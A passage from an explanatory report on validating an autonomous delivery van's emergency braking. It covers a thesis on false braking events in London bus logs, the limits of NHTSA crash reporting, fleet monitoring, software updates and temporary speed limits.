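An error of that size would eliminate the van's safety margin. If the van stopped just short of the shape in a simulation by braking at 6 metres per second squared, but its real brakes delivered only 78% of that, it would reach the shape at about 23 mph. The 78% figure comes from only seven events on one bus, so it should not be applied to other vehicles, but any developer can make the same comparison with a few dozen stops on a track.

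### Finding false braking in bus logs

Gong and Wang then looked for false braking in ordinary service, using 3,160 log files from 20 Volvo buses in London. Each file covered one continuous recording session between December 2023 and May 2026. The buses had automatic emergency braking, but the data came from a setting described in the thesis as "shadow-mode or non-intervention". In shadow mode, software makes decisions without controlling the vehicle, so the logs may not show how the bus would have behaved with the system fully in control.

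Their program first picked out events in which the emergency braking was active, the bus was moving faster than 10 km/h, and the estimated deceleration was at least 1.5 metres per second squared. It found 123 events in 117 files. The program then classed an event as false if it met either of two conditions:

- The time to collision was longer than 1.4 seconds or v / (2 × 3), whichever was greater, where v is the bus's speed in metres per second.
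- The driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's activation.

The time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. The researchers also used a version that allows for changes in that speed. By these criteria, 63 of the 123 events (51%) were false. Each condition applied to 42 of the 63, including 21 to which both applied.

Drivers pressed the accelerator in 23 of the 63 false events but in only one of the other 60. This gives the labels some independent support, because accelerating suggests that the driver saw nothing to worry about.

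But the 51% depends heavily on the definition. In 60 of the 123 events, the radar detected no object ahead. The program still counted 43 of these as justified, because the driver happened to be braking and no time to collision could be calculated. The share of false events would rise to 86% if all 43 were false, and fall to 34% if only the time to collision counted. Video could settle many of these cases, but the researchers had it for only one event, in which it confirmed a real threat.

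The events were also concentrated in a few vehicles. One bus accounted for 37 of the 123 events and 27 of the 63 false ones, while six buses had none. A badly aligned sensor or an unusual route could explain this, and either would call for a different remedy than changing the whole fleet's threshold. The thesis gives no mileage, so a rate per mile cannot be calculated, but there was on average one false event per 50 recording sessions.

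A developer could not use the same criteria for the van, because it has no driver whose use of the pedals could confirm or contradict the software's decision. The time limit would also penalize early, gentle braking, which works best. At 50 mph the limit is 3.7 seconds, and the van first detects the shape when it is about four seconds away. If the van immediately began to brake at 2 metres per second squared, the program would class the braking as false even if the shape turned out to be a person.

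Once a driverless vehicle has stopped near an object or driven past it, its sensors have had a much closer view, and a reviewer can usually tell a shadow from a tyre. The developer can then check the software's calibration by comparing its early estimates with what each object really was.

The bus method also cannot find missed hazards, which are the more serious mistake, because it starts from events in which the system requested braking. To find them, a developer would have to search the logs for objects that the van passed over, touched or avoided late, including those that the software discarded at the time.

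### Monitoring after release

US crash reports provide only part of this information. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash within five days if the automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds before it and at least one of these things happened: somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Companies report certain less serious crashes monthly. The agency expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems, and is seeking approval to keep collecting reports for another three years.

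Many errors in the threshold would never appear in NHTSA's crash reports. If the van stops for a shadow and nobody hits it, there is no crash to report. If a car bumps into the van from behind and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the crash may also go unreported, since the monthly reports focus on costlier damage and on crashes in which the automated vehicle did the striking. Driving over a person-sized heap of rags without slowing is a dangerous decision, but it leaves no record with NHTSA either.

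Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without mileage. It also wants reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain and whether anyone was assisting it remotely. The UN rules require continuous monitoring and a recorder for safety-relevant data. For the van, that data should include the object's scores over time and the planner's penalties.

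Needless stops come to light much sooner than failures to stop when necessary. Suppose a company's 1,000 vans meet a total of 100 unidentified objects a day. If 5% of these encounters end in a needless stop, the company sees about 35 such stops a week, and it would notice within days if an update doubled that number. But if one object in a million is a person lying in the road, the fleet would meet one about every 27 years.

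A company that adjusts its threshold in response to what it sees on the road will tend to raise it, because each needless stop produces a complaint or a late parcel, while the extra danger from a higher threshold may have no visible effect for years. The company should therefore raise the threshold only if the track trials with dummies support it, however many complaints it has received about stops for shadows.

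### Updates and temporary limits

An update can correct a threshold across the whole fleet in a few days, but it weakens the evidence collected so far. Miles driven with the old detector are poor evidence about a new one. A change in one module can also affect another, as when Waymo's new predictions triggered an old rule about giving way. Consumer Reports welcomes the UN draft's safety management system and safety case partly because they should keep safety claims valid as the software changes. The developer has to repeat the staged trials and the replay with each version that could affect the response to unidentified objects.

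A sensible next step is to run the new version in shadow mode, which can reveal thousands of disagreements with the current version while the current version keeps control. The company can then install the update on a few vehicles, although problems may take longer to detect in a small group. With 50 of the 1,000 vans, the company would expect fewer than two needless stops a week, so it could take a couple of months to detect a doubling of that rate.

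If the fault is dangerous, the company should restrict where, when or how fast the vehicles drive before it has a fix, as Waymo did for flooded roads and freeways. A developer can calculate a suitable speed limit from the distance at which detection is reliable. The van's lidar beams are sure to land on a tyre only within 57 metres. If the van takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the object and another 0.5 seconds before the brakes act, it can stop in that distance from speeds up to about 37 mph, braking at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. From 50 mph, it would have to brake at about 6 metres per second squared.

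The lower speed adds about four minutes to a ten-mile trip, which the company can build into its delivery schedule. The company could apply the limit only at night if the trials show that, in daylight, the van's cameras make up for the gap between lidar beams.

The company should decide what would justify lifting the limit before late deliveries create pressure to do so. The van has to pass the trials again at 50 mph, with the dummy, the tyre and the shadow, using the software it will use on the road. Safe driving at 37 mph is not enough, just as Uber's tests at 25 mph were weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.
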